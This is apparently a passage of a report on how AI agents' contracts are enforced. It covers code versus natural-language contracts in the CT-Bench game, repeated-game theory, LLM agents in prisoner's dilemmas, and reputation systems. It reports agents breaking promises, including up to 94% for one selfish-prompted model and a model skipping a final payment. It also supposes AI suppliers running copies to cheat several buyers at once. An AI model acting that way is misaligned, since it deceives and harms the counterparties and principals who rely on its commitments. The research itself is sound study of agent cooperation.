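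However, people may not be right that often. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites earlier studies in which human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time in one setting and 66% in another. Human reviewers are also slow and expensive. If a proper review costs 50 and the loser pays all of it, an honest supplier still gains slightly by appealing, but the average profit from cleaning falls to about 1.3, and delivering junk is again the better choice. Appeal to a human therefore suits large contracts, or marketplaces that can spread the cost of a few reviews over many small deals.

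## The same bargain written in code and in words

Wyse and colleagues compared coded and natural-language contracts in CT-Bench, their board game of coloured squares and chips. Agents with natural-language contracts did much worse than agents with coded ones, and on some boards they did worse than agents with no contract at all. The model that judged the natural-language contracts made very few errors in the rulings the researchers checked. With a judge that rarely makes mistakes, the two kinds of contract should work about equally well, provided they contain the same terms.

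### The game

Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each step uses up one chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips because the goal square is green. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six steps, so a player that completes it using only its own chips has 10 of its 16 left and scores 20 + 50 = 70. The highest joint total is therefore 140. Normalised joint reward is the players' total divided by 140.

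In the main version of the game, players cannot swap chips. They can only promise to spend chips on a number of each other's later moves, and either can later refuse. A player gives up a chip worth 5 points to keep a promise, and its partner can lose all 70 points if it doesn't. A player that already has what it needs gains 5 points by refusing, much as the buyer in the dataset deal gains 7 by not paying once it has the data.

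Of the 80 boards, 20 are independent, meaning each player can finish alone. Another 20 are mutually dependent, meaning each player needs exactly two chips from the other. The remaining 40 are asymmetric, meaning Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

Each of six models played against a copy of itself and was prompted to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. Without contracts, the models broke 32% of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

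### The three contracts

In the games with contracts, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before anybody moved. For the *compiled* contract, a judge model turned the negotiation into a structured record of which player would pay for which square. Both players had to accept the record, and the game then carried it out.

The natural-language contract began with the same negotiation but produced no record, so the judge had to interpret the conversation at every move.

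Under the *points* contract, players promised each other part of their score for finishing. The contract moved no chips, but it could give a player a reason to keep its promises. In one asymmetric game, two copies of GPT-4.1 agreed that Blue would give Red 18 points from its score for finishing and get nothing in return. Red could spend a 5-point chip on Blue's move and still gain 13 points.

### How the agents did

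The table gives the normalised joint reward for each model, averaged over all the boards.

| Model | No contract | Compiled | Worded | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
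| Average | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Contracts written in code raised the average from 0.77 to 0.89, but nearly all of the gain came from the three models that had done worst without a contract. The other three had little room to improve. Contracts written in natural language had mixed effects, with Qwen-3-235B gaining 0.15 and Llama-4-Maverick losing 0.20.

The gap was widest on the mutually dependent boards. Both players reached the goal in 79% of games with compiled contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts.

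Neither form of contract made the agents noticeably more honest. They could still make ordinary promises about squares the contract didn't cover, and they broke 29% of these under compiled contracts and 33% under natural-language ones. With compiled contracts, though, agents relied less on promises, making 38% fewer than they did without a contract.

Whether that helps depends on the partner. Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the mutually dependent boards. When GPT-4.1 moved second, its average scores were:

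| Partner | Promises the partner kept, without a contract | No contract | Compiled | Worded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 70.5 | 59.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 6 of 102 | 3.2 | 48.5 | 25.8 |

Either contract was far better than none when the partner broke almost every promise, but both lowered GPT-4.1's score when the partner kept every promise. Each figure comes from only 20 games, though the differences are large.

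In a second version of the game, players swap chips immediately, so they have no chance to break a promise. Compiled contracts helped much less there, raising the average from 0.81 to 0.84, which suggests that they helped in the first version mainly by making later payments certain. Worded contracts lowered the average to 0.73, and from 0.93 to 0.64 on mutually dependent boards, a drop that broken promises can't explain.

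### Who gained on the asymmetric boards

Compiled contracts raised Blue's average score on the asymmetric boards by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. In 49% of these contracts, the two players covered the same number of squares, although only Blue needed help. Red gains nothing from an even exchange when it can already take the shortest route alone, because it saves as many chips as it spends.

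Without a contract, no model ever got both players to score more than they could have alone on these boards. With compiled contracts, both players did so in about 6% of games. Red's principal might reasonably question its agent's decision to sign, since the agent had been told to be selfish. The agents bargained harder over points, and in 39% of the points contracts on asymmetric boards, only one player was promised anything.

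### Why the worded contracts did worse

Wyse and colleagues think that agents relied too heavily on their worded contracts and stopped looking for the further trades they needed. On the mutually dependent boards, the two players need a total of four chips from each other. Contracts of both kinds covered about 2.6 squares a game, so most pairs had to arrange more payments during play. Agents with compiled contracts made 1.4 further arrangements a game, compared with only 0.7 for agents with worded ones. Adding these to the 2.6 squares already covered gives 4.0 for compiled contracts and 3.3 for worded ones. The sum is rough, since one arrangement can cover several moves and the partner may not honour it, but it fits the results.

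The agents' written reasoning supports this. When agents declined to trade, they cited the contract in 94% of cases if it was written in words and 74% if it was compiled into code. The same pattern appeared in the version with immediate swaps, where a lack of trust should matter least.

This explains how the worded contracts did harm, but not which feature of them was responsible. With the compiled form, each player was asked to confirm a short list of covered squares and could consult it during play, so it could easily see if a square on its route was missing. The worded form left a transcript that might contain rejected offers and mistakes. In one negotiation, Red offered a red chip for a blue square, and the players needed several more messages to correct the terms. A confirmed summary in ordinary English might have removed much of the difference between the two forms without any code.

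Errors by the judge are a less likely cause. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 mistakes in 1,155 moves that the judge had approved, and each time the judge had confused a square with a nearby one. They did not check for moves that the judge wrongly refused, and such a refusal could strand a player. But agents made about as many moves under worded contracts as under compiled ones, so wrongful refusals were probably uncommon.

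### What the comparison tested

The contracts compiled into code and those written in words were both self-executing, so the results are not evidence that code works better than an unenforced promise in words. The games without a contract don't provide that comparison either, because their players also didn't get the eight turns of planning.

The penalties may have differed between the two forms. Under the compiled form, a giver that lacked a promised chip scored zero at once. Wyse and colleagues state this rule only for that form but describe transfers under the worded form as working the same way, so it is unclear whether the penalty applied there too. It probably made little difference, because a player had 14 chips of its own colour and the board had only seven squares of that colour, so it would rarely run out. It could still lack a promised chip if the contract named the wrong colour.

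The game also had very little need for ordinary language. The prompt called for terms giving a giver and a colour for each square, all of which a structured record can hold. Nothing on the board changes during play, so a judge had no unforeseen events to deal with. Wyse and colleagues expect that compiled contracts may do less well in a more volatile setting.

Most of the results come from a single run per board. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the ranking of the contracts held. With the extra runs, though, the share of games in which both players finished shifted by 10 percentage points under worded contracts but by about 3 or less under compiled ones, so the single-run figures for worded contracts are the least certain. Much stronger models have since replaced all six models tested, and they may be better at noticing what a conversation left unsettled.

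Some evidence suggests that newer models respond more to what a contract term allows than to its wording. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol a one-off hold-up game and told them to maximise profit. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product, which raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. If the buyer can only buy at 15 or not at all, adapting earns the seller 15 − 8 = 7. If the buyer can ignore that price and make its own offer, the seller is as exposed to hold-up as it would be without a contract.

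Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 864 games where the buyer could renegotiate, where the price of 15 was only a reference, or where there was no contract. Rewriting the rules in plain language, without payoff formulas, hardly changed the sellers' choices. People behaved differently in an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, where a renegotiable option raised the share of pairs with investment from 41.5% to 67.2%. A written price seems to have influenced those people even though the buyer could ignore it, but it did not influence the agents. Yao and colleagues had software apply the rules in every version, however, so their result is weak evidence about contracts that a judge must interpret.

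### Bargaining in words, settling in numbers

An earlier experiment combined the two forms. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (2023), Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues had language-model agents negotiate in English inside the video game Minecraft. They added a mechanism for judging contracts, based on the formal contracts used with learning agents, and each agent revised its plan using the judge's feedback. Wyse and colleagues describe these contracts as changes to the agents' reward functions.

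In one task, two agents called Gizmo and Glitch shared a mine. Twelve pieces of iron were worth 4 emeralds each to Gizmo, and six diamonds were worth 5 each to Glitch. They agreed that each would mine what it valued more, which gave Gizmo 48 emeralds and Glitch 30. Gizmo offered to transfer 9 emeralds to Glitch, which would have left each with 39. Glitch argued that diamonds took more effort to mine, and they settled on 11, leaving Gizmo with 37 and Glitch with 41. Ordinary language let Glitch bring up effort, which the emerald values didn't include, and the final terms were still simple enough to check by counting.

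In another task, a version of the river-cleaning game Cleanup, two negotiated contracts both worked better than no contract, but giving each agent a permanent job worked better than making them take turns. Contracts of the same form can evidently differ considerably in value, so a comparison of forms has to hold the terms constant or average over many negotiations. The Minecraft experiments were preliminary and did not compare code with words.

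### A fairer test of language

To test the effect of form alone, researchers would give both groups identical terms and penalties. One group would confirm a short summary in English and the other a structured record. Running each form with and without automatic execution would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of enforcement. The researchers would also need to count the judge's wrongful refusals and let the players argue their cases, since a judge that reads a finished conversation accurately may do worse when both sides are trying to persuade it.

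The test would also need a world that changes after the agents sign. In CT-Bench, for example, some squares could switch colour during play. A record that makes Red supply a red chip for a certain square is useless to Blue once that square turns blue. If Red had agreed in words to get Blue to the goal, a judge could require it to supply a chip for a different square instead. Red might object that it never agreed to that. The test would show whether the flexibility was worth such disputes.

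ContractSim, the catering game, already has surprises of this kind, but it lacks a mechanism to execute the contract and a judge to hear excuses during the game. Adding both would bring it close to the test that CT-Bench leaves out. Sajja and colleagues found that agents rarely wrote contingency clauses unless prompted, so some games should start with those clauses already in the contract. Otherwise, a poor result for natural-language contracts might only mean that the agents had left those clauses out.

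## Why repeated dealing and mutual benefit sustain compliance

Agents that expect to trade again may keep a contract without a program or judge to enforce it, because a breach could lose them the other's future business. Suppose the buyer's agent needs a newly cleaned dataset every month on the usual terms: the dataset is worth 10 to the buyer, costs the seller 4 to clean and sells for 7. If either side breaches, they never trade again.

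Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of next month's deal relative to this month's. It can also stand for the chance that dealings continue for another month. If both sides always perform, each gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A supplier that takes the money without delivering gets 7 once and nothing afterwards. It therefore complies if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 7, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. A buyer that takes the data without paying gets 10 once, so it complies only if δ is at least 0.7. If δ is the chance of continuing after each deal, a δ of 0.7 means the parties make three and a third deals on average.

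An agreement that both sides keep for this reason is self-enforcing. The threat to stop trading is credible, unlike the supplier's threat to spend 2 on a complaint after a one-off deal. Once each side expects the other to breach, it does best by refusing to trade and loses nothing by doing so.

### The price that is hardest to cheat on

At a price of p, the buyer makes 10 − p on each deal and the supplier makes p − 4. By the same reasoning, the buyer complies if δ ≥ p/10 and the supplier complies if δ ≥ 4/p.

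| Price | Lowest δ for the buyer | Lowest δ for the supplier | Lowest δ for the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 6.32 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The agreement is safest at a price of about 6.32, where it holds for any δ above about 0.63. An equal split of the gains, at a price of 7, is slightly less safe because the buyer has more to gain from a breach. The party with the least to lose relative to what it could gain breaks the deal. An agent that bargains the price down to 5 gets better terms, but its supplier will keep the deal only if δ is at least 0.8.

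Compliance depends on the size of the joint gain as well as how it is divided. If cleaning cost 8 instead of 4, the joint gain would be only 2, and even the safest price (about 8.94) would require a δ of 0.89.

Compliance can be easier to sustain if the supplier always delivers first. The supplier then cannot take payment without delivering, so only the buyer's condition matters. In that case, a price just above 4 sustains compliance with a δ just above 0.4.

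### What the folk theorem allows

These calculations are a special case of the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong version for two-player games that repeat forever. If the players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce any achievable combination of payoffs that is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least what it could secure whatever the other does.

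Repeated dealing makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it. In the dataset deal, either side can secure 0 by refusing to trade, so patient agents could settle on any price between 4 and 10, or wastefully trade only every other month. They could also never trade at all, since permanent mutual breach is an equilibrium at every δ.

Repeated dealing makes an unenforced agreement in words useful. The buyer's promise to pay was cheap talk in a one-off deal, but in a repeated deal it can settle which of the many equilibria the two sides will play, by fixing what each must do and what counts as a breach. Both sides have to understand the terms the same way. If the buyer thinks "clean" includes current postcodes and the supplier doesn't, the buyer could take honest work for a breach and end the relationship.

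### Informal promises next to formal terms

Economists call informal agreements that rest on future dealings relational contracts. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) point out in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that such a contract can depend on things both parties observe but cannot prove to an outsider. For example, the buyer could promise a bonus for careful work on the addresses.

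The same economists started from the pay system at the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, which combined a fixed rate for each piece with a discretionary bonus for qualities such as dependability and cooperation. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022), in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, give the condition under which an employer will actually pay a promised bonus B:

B ≤ (V − F)/r.

Here V is the joint gain per period while the promise holds, and r is the interest rate per period, so 1/r equals δ/(1 − δ). F is the joint gain the parties would fall back on after a broken promise, which is the larger of what they would get from the best purely formal contract and from separating. Levin (2003) called this kind of condition the dynamic enforcement constraint.

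Formal terms can make this condition easier to satisfy. Suppose the buyer's agent has only 3.5 to put in escrow and promises to pay the other 3.5. The escrow would be useless in a one-off deal, because the supplier would spend 4 on cleaning and could count on only 3.5. But in a repeated deal, the escrow halves what the buyer can withhold, so the δ that the buyer needs falls from 0.7 to about 0.54.

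Formal terms can also crowd out informal ones. Suppose an escrow service can handle the whole price, but its fees and unreliable tests leave each side with 2 per deal instead of 3. A buyer that cheats on an informal deal can now keep trading through escrow, so it loses only 1 a month in future gains. It will keep the informal agreement only if δ is at least 0.875. If δ is 0.8, two agents that would have earned 3 each by trusting each other will use the service and earn 2 each.

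In a model by Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, even a mediocre formal contract can rule out every relational contract, including better ones, so the parties may be better off without the formal option. Cheap machine-enforced contracts could likewise rule out the trust-based agreements that agents now rely on. The loss would be larger the more a deal's value depends on care that code can't measure.

Ownership of the goods also affects compliance. In Baker and colleagues' model, a supplier that owns what it makes has some recourse if the buyer withholds a bonus, because the buyer must still pay to get the goods. But the supplier then has a reason to put effort into making the goods attractive to other customers, which strengthens its bargaining position without helping this buyer.

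According to Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, almost all contracts rely on both external enforcement and self-enforcement. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. He found that businesses seldom used legal sanctions to settle disputes, and often relied on a handshake or "a man's word" even when the risks were serious. Ten of 12 purchasing agents said that the small print on their order forms frequently conflicted with the supplier's, yet they usually treated the purchase as complete.

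Macaulay's sample was not random, and he warned that it might be biased. The interviews also show that trusting the other side is not always enough. One lawyer was tired of hearing "We can trust old Max" when the problem was reaching an agreement that both sides understood, not honesty.

### Last deals, large orders and mistakes

If both agents know that there will be exactly ten deals, neither risks losing future business by breaching the tenth, so both breach. Nothing they do in the ninth deal can then affect the tenth, so they breach the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, back to the first. This is called backward induction. In the catering game, GPT-5.6 Sol breached only at the end, when it skipped the final payment.

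One remedy is to leave the end date open, which *CoopEval* treats as essential for rational cooperation through repetition. Another is to have the buyer post a bond of more than 7, returned only after the final payment. Backward induction can also fail without these remedies. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long game with a known end, a little uncertainty about the other player's payoffs can support almost any individually rational outcome. If the buyer might keep its word whatever its payoff, a supplier that cheats in the first deal risks losing nine more good deals.

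A single large order can make breach worthwhile even when the dealings have no known end. At a δ of 0.9, future deals are worth 3 × 0.9/0.1 = 27 to the buyer, far more than the 7 it could save by not paying for one dataset. But if it orders four datasets at once, it can save 28 by not paying, so breach becomes the better choice. Splitting the order into four deliveries, each with its own payment, limits the saving from a missed payment to 7, so the buyer again does better by paying.

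Something similar happened between General Motors and Fisher Body, which made its car bodies. According to Klein's *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, their contract worked well for more than five years, until demand for the bodies rose far beyond what anyone had expected. The increase pushed the arrangement outside its self-enforcing range, and Fisher took advantage of General Motors' contractual obligation to buy. The formal terms failed to prevent this opportunism and also gave Fisher the means for it.

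Good alternatives weaken self-enforcement, just as the mediocre escrow service does. If a buyer that cheats can immediately replace the supplier on the same terms, it loses nothing by cheating, however patient it is. The threat of lost business then works only if other suppliers hear about the breach.

Mistakes can also trigger punishment when nobody has cheated. Suppose δ is 0.95, and in 5% of deals an error makes honest performance look like a breach. Without errors, each side could expect to earn 60 in total. If any apparent breach ends trade for good, expected earnings fall to about 31. Pausing trade for four months instead would still deter deliberate breach, and would raise expected earnings to about 51. Punishment should therefore last only as long as needed to make cheating unprofitable.

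The two sides may negotiate away even a short pause, because both would gain by starting again immediately after a breach, and two agents could agree to do so in seconds. A buyer that expects this has no reason to pay in the first place. The supplier could instead demand the missing 7 and a further 1 before it resumes. At a δ of 0.95, a buyer that breaches would gain 7 now and lose 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 next month. After a breach, the buyer would rather pay the 8 than lose the relationship, and the supplier has no reason to waive a penalty that it receives itself.

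### Whose future counts when agents can be copied or reset

All these calculations assume that the party that breaches also bears the later loss. An agent that runs for one contract and then shuts down has no future business of its own, but its principal may have plenty. The relevant δ is therefore the principal's, and it affects the agent's behavior only if training or instructions make the agent consider the principal's future. A sentence in the prompt may be enough to do this, as Sajja and colleagues found in the catering game.

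Agents can also forget past dealings. A new copy of the supplier's agent cannot refuse to deal with a buyer for cheating last month unless the principal keeps a record and gives the copy access to it. When an agent's model is replaced, years of good dealings with the old model are a poor guide to how the new one will behave.

Frequent trade between agents supports compliance only if inspection is fast too. An agent that trades every minute barely discounts the next deal, which can help sustain compliance, but more faults can also accumulate before anyone notices. If the buyer discovers junk data only after n deals, the supplier complies only if δⁿ, rather than δ, is at least 4/7. With a δ of 0.999, the buyer has to notice within 559 deals, which is about nine hours at one deal a minute.

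Copies of the same model may cooperate even when they have no future dealings to protect, because each expects the other to make the same choice it does. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) studied over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that this expectation mattered more than whether the other agent was a copy. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. Experiments that pair a model with itself may therefore overstate how well repeated dealing would sustain cooperation between strangers.

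### Language models in repeated games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) had five early models play ten-round games, including a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated. If a partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. When the researchers told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it would resume cooperation.

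The game had a known length of ten rounds, so defection was the equilibrium choice in every round. Akata and colleagues accept that this could justify GPT-4's unforgiving play. It does not explain why GPT-4 kept cooperating to the end with a partner that never defected. Its behavior looks more like following a simple rule, in which it cooperates until the other side defects and then never cooperates again, than like reasoning about the number of rounds left.

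A more direct way to find such rules is to ask a model what it would do after each possible outcome. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) did this 50 times per situation in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, using neutral labels for the two actions. Each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector received 5 and its partner 0. Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 41 times in 50.

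Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after a partner had exploited it, and returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. A partner that always defects against this strategy alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1, which average 3, the same as steady cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, defecting is better whenever the game might end, so the punishment is slightly too short to deter it. Claude's strategy still won 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies, since the others mostly cooperated too.

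Pal and colleagues then told the models that each round had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of being the last. In theory, players should become less tolerant as that chance rises. Gemini and GPT-5 changed in roughly that direction, while Claude and Llama 3.3 did not change at all. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result and notes that the chance of continuing affects human cooperation in such games more than any other factor. In a game of exactly ten rounds, four of the models cooperated to the end, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round.

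So most of these models cooperated by default, not because they had worked out what future dealings were worth. Adding one sentence to the prompt, "Maximize your own number of points", made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always, although steady cooperation would have earned them more with a partner that reciprocated. A principal that wants to benefit from repeated dealing should probably tell its agent about the relationship, not just tell it to maximise profit.

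In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Mukul Singh (2025) entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these, and sometimes better, and they adapted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy.

In games much longer than ten rounds, agents often cooperate less when they can see a long history. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of seven open models in four social dilemmas lasting up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The number of past rounds an agent could see ranged from none to 80. With no history, most models cooperated little. A history of one to five rounds usually helped, but longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B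 cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80.

The researchers' explanation resembles the problem of mistakes described above. An occasional defection provokes retaliation, and agents shown a long history keep seeing and reacting to both. To test whether the history's content mattered or only its length, the researchers showed agents 80 rounds in one game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially. Asking agents to reason in writing before choosing generally made the decline worse. In one game, Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it.

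A complete record of past dealings can therefore be harmful if an agent reads it as a list of grievances. Liu and colleagues suggest selective forgetting or summaries as possible remedies. For contracts, marking a late delivery as excused or compensated might have the same effect without hiding anything.

They also trained one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits from a single game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 34.8% to 100% in a game of trust, neither of which was in the training examples. But 98% of the examples that passed the filter for this kind of reasoning ended in cooperation, so the model may have simply learned to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates is easy to cheat, and games between two copies with the same training don't test whether it would stop dealing with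 a partner that never paid.

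## Reputation as enforcement

Reputation can threaten an agent with lost business even when it has no lasting relationship with any one partner, because many possible partners can see its lasting record.

Suppose the supplier in the monthly dataset deal meets a new buyer each time. If it takes the 7 without delivering, future buyers learn of the breach with probability q and then refuse to trade with it. Cheating gains it 4 now and puts at risk future deals worth 3δ/(1 − δ), so the supplier complies if

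3δq/(1 − δ) ≥ 4.

At a δ of 0.8, the future deals are worth 12, so q must be at least 1/3 to deter the supplier from cheating. A buyer gains 7 by not paying, so deterring a buyer requires a q of at least 7/12, or about 0.58. If q is 1, the supplier needs a δ of at least 4/7, the same as with a single lasting partner. Reputation can therefore at best match a lasting relationship, and an agent with too little future business will cheat however fast news travels.

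The calculation also assumes one breach at a time. An AI supplier can run several copies of itself under one name. If four copies each cheat a different buyer in the same minute, the supplier gains 16 and risks only 12.

Reputation can enforce a contract only if the supplier keeps the same identity from one deal to the next and somebody reports the breach accurately. Other buyers must then refuse to trade with that supplier, even if refusing means giving up a favorable deal or harming their own records.

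### Medieval merchants

The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century through overseas agents. Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that they formed a coalition that relied on reputation, because merchants often could not observe their agents or take them to court. On this account, an agent who cheated one member lost the business of all. Faille, reviewing a later book by Greif, describes a letter from a trader whose associate had failed to pay two of the trader's creditors. The creditors had written to merchants all around the Mediterranean, and the trader complained that their condemnations had "reached everyone", which corresponds to a high q in the dataset deal.

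Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reply that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agency agreements. They accept that some traders had a network of trusted associates who helped with informal enforcement. Greif's first response, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, maintains that the law played only a marginal role. A later response, *The Maghribi traders*, points out that Edwards and Ogilvie first called use of the legal system widespread, then said that selection bias in the surviving documents made its importance impossible to measure. Goldberg's book on the same merchants describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms to manage distant agents. The case is therefore weak evidence that reputation can support trade without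 courts.

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) offer a more formal model in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, based on the fairs of medieval Champagne. A private judge, the "law merchant", keeps a list of traders who owe damages. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge a small fee to check whether the other side is on the list. A trader who has checked and is then cheated can claim damages. A cheat who refuses to pay them goes on the list, and others stop trading with that person.

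This design gives victims a reason to report breaches, since they may get their money back, and gives traders a reason to check the list, since they cannot complain later if they don't. Nobody has to study a stranger's whole history. An AI marketplace could copy the design cheaply, but it would depend on the judge being accurate and honest. A corrupt judge could demand payment to keep a name off the list.

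### Judging an agent that refuses to trade

Biologists study reputation as *indirect reciprocity*, in which an agent helps those who have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled players who meet at random. One player, the donor, can give up an amount c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. Helping adds 1 to the donor's image score and refusing subtracts 1. Cooperation can last only if the chance of knowing the other player's score exceeds c/b. If cleaning the dataset were a favour in which the donor gave up 4 and the recipient gained 10, that chance would have to exceed 0.4.

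In one simulation with 100 players, a strategy of helping anyone with a score of 0 or more had taken over by generation 166. With random mutations, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Players who helped everyone gradually replaced those who checked scores, and defectors then exploited these indiscriminate helpers.

Under image scoring, a player who refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, and this flaw matters for contracts. In the dataset deal, a supplier that turned down a buyer with a history of not paying would damage its own record. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes Sugden's alternative, called standing. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing, so a player can turn away a cheat without losing standing.

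Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically through rules of this kind and found eight that can keep cooperation stable. All of these "leading eight" consider whom an action affected when judging it. Their model assumed that everyone always agrees about who is good. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). In their main simulations, each observer saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of those. Five of the eight rules could not sustain any cooperation when competing with players who always helped and players who never did. Even under the best rule, consistent standing, cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

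One disagreement leads to others. If a supplier wrongly believes that a buyer cheated, it refuses the buyer's order. Observers who think well of the buyer then lower their opinion of the supplier and may refuse to deal with it.

Formal contracts have an advantage for reputation because an escrow program can publish the same result to everyone, such as "paid on Friday" or "file failed the test", whereas observers can easily disagree about whether a supplier took "reasonable care". But a record of only the program's results omits whatever the program couldn't check.

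It is also unclear whether agents that learned from human text would apply a standing rule. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) found that people judged a refusal to help a bad partner as neither good nor bad. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes a matching rule, "Staying", which leaves a player's reputation unchanged after any dealing with a bad partner. A registry could easily apply this rule, but it did less well with noisy information. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, players used it 24% of the time, compared with 89% for consistent standing.

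### The price of a new name

Reputation does not deter a cheat that can return under another name, a practice known as whitewashing. If new identities are free, the supplier can take 7 from a different buyer every month without being punished. Buyers that expect this will not pay any stranger in advance, even an honest one.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. They proved that when a large population of players is matched at random, and players can change their names and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this convention does. The loss from distrusting newcomers therefore comes from players being able to change names freely, and a more welcoming convention would not remove it.

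An alternative is to charge a fee, F, for each identity. Suppose δ is 0.8. A supplier that cheats gains 4 now but must buy a new name next month, so cheating is unprofitable if 0.8F is at least 4, which requires a fee of at least 5. A fee of 5 would take a third of the 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 that an honest supplier can expect to earn from all its trade. A supplier that wants to make only one sale would earn 3, less than the fee, so it would stay out. *Cheap Pseudonyms, Privacy, and Sex Offenders* (2007) quotes Friedman and Resnick as saying that a fee may exclude poor people and those who are still exploring.

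Dues cost honest newcomers about as much. A new supplier that had to sell its first two datasets at cost, and deliver them before payment, would give up 3 + 2.4 = 5.4. A refundable deposit would cost honest agents less, because they would lose only the use of the money. But somebody would have to decide which agents forfeit their deposits, and the deposit would be only as reliable as those decisions.

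### Experiments with language-model agents

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini form opinions of each other. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner with a score from −1 to 1. It can share this opinion with other agents, and it decides whether to keep the partner as a contact. The agents also describe how others probably see them.

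The three test scenarios were a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The investment game is the closest to a contract. A trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds, an investor hands over money, the money doubles, and the trustee chooses whether to keep to the agreed division. The table gives the cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

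| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little, perhaps because 20 agents soon learn about each other directly. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, which would be a weakness in a system meant to warn of cheats. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut ties with defectors, but no version tested reputations without the ability to cut ties, so it is unclear how much that ability contributed. Some of the effect may also come from the prompts, since asking an agent how others see it could encourage good behaviour even if no one else finds out.

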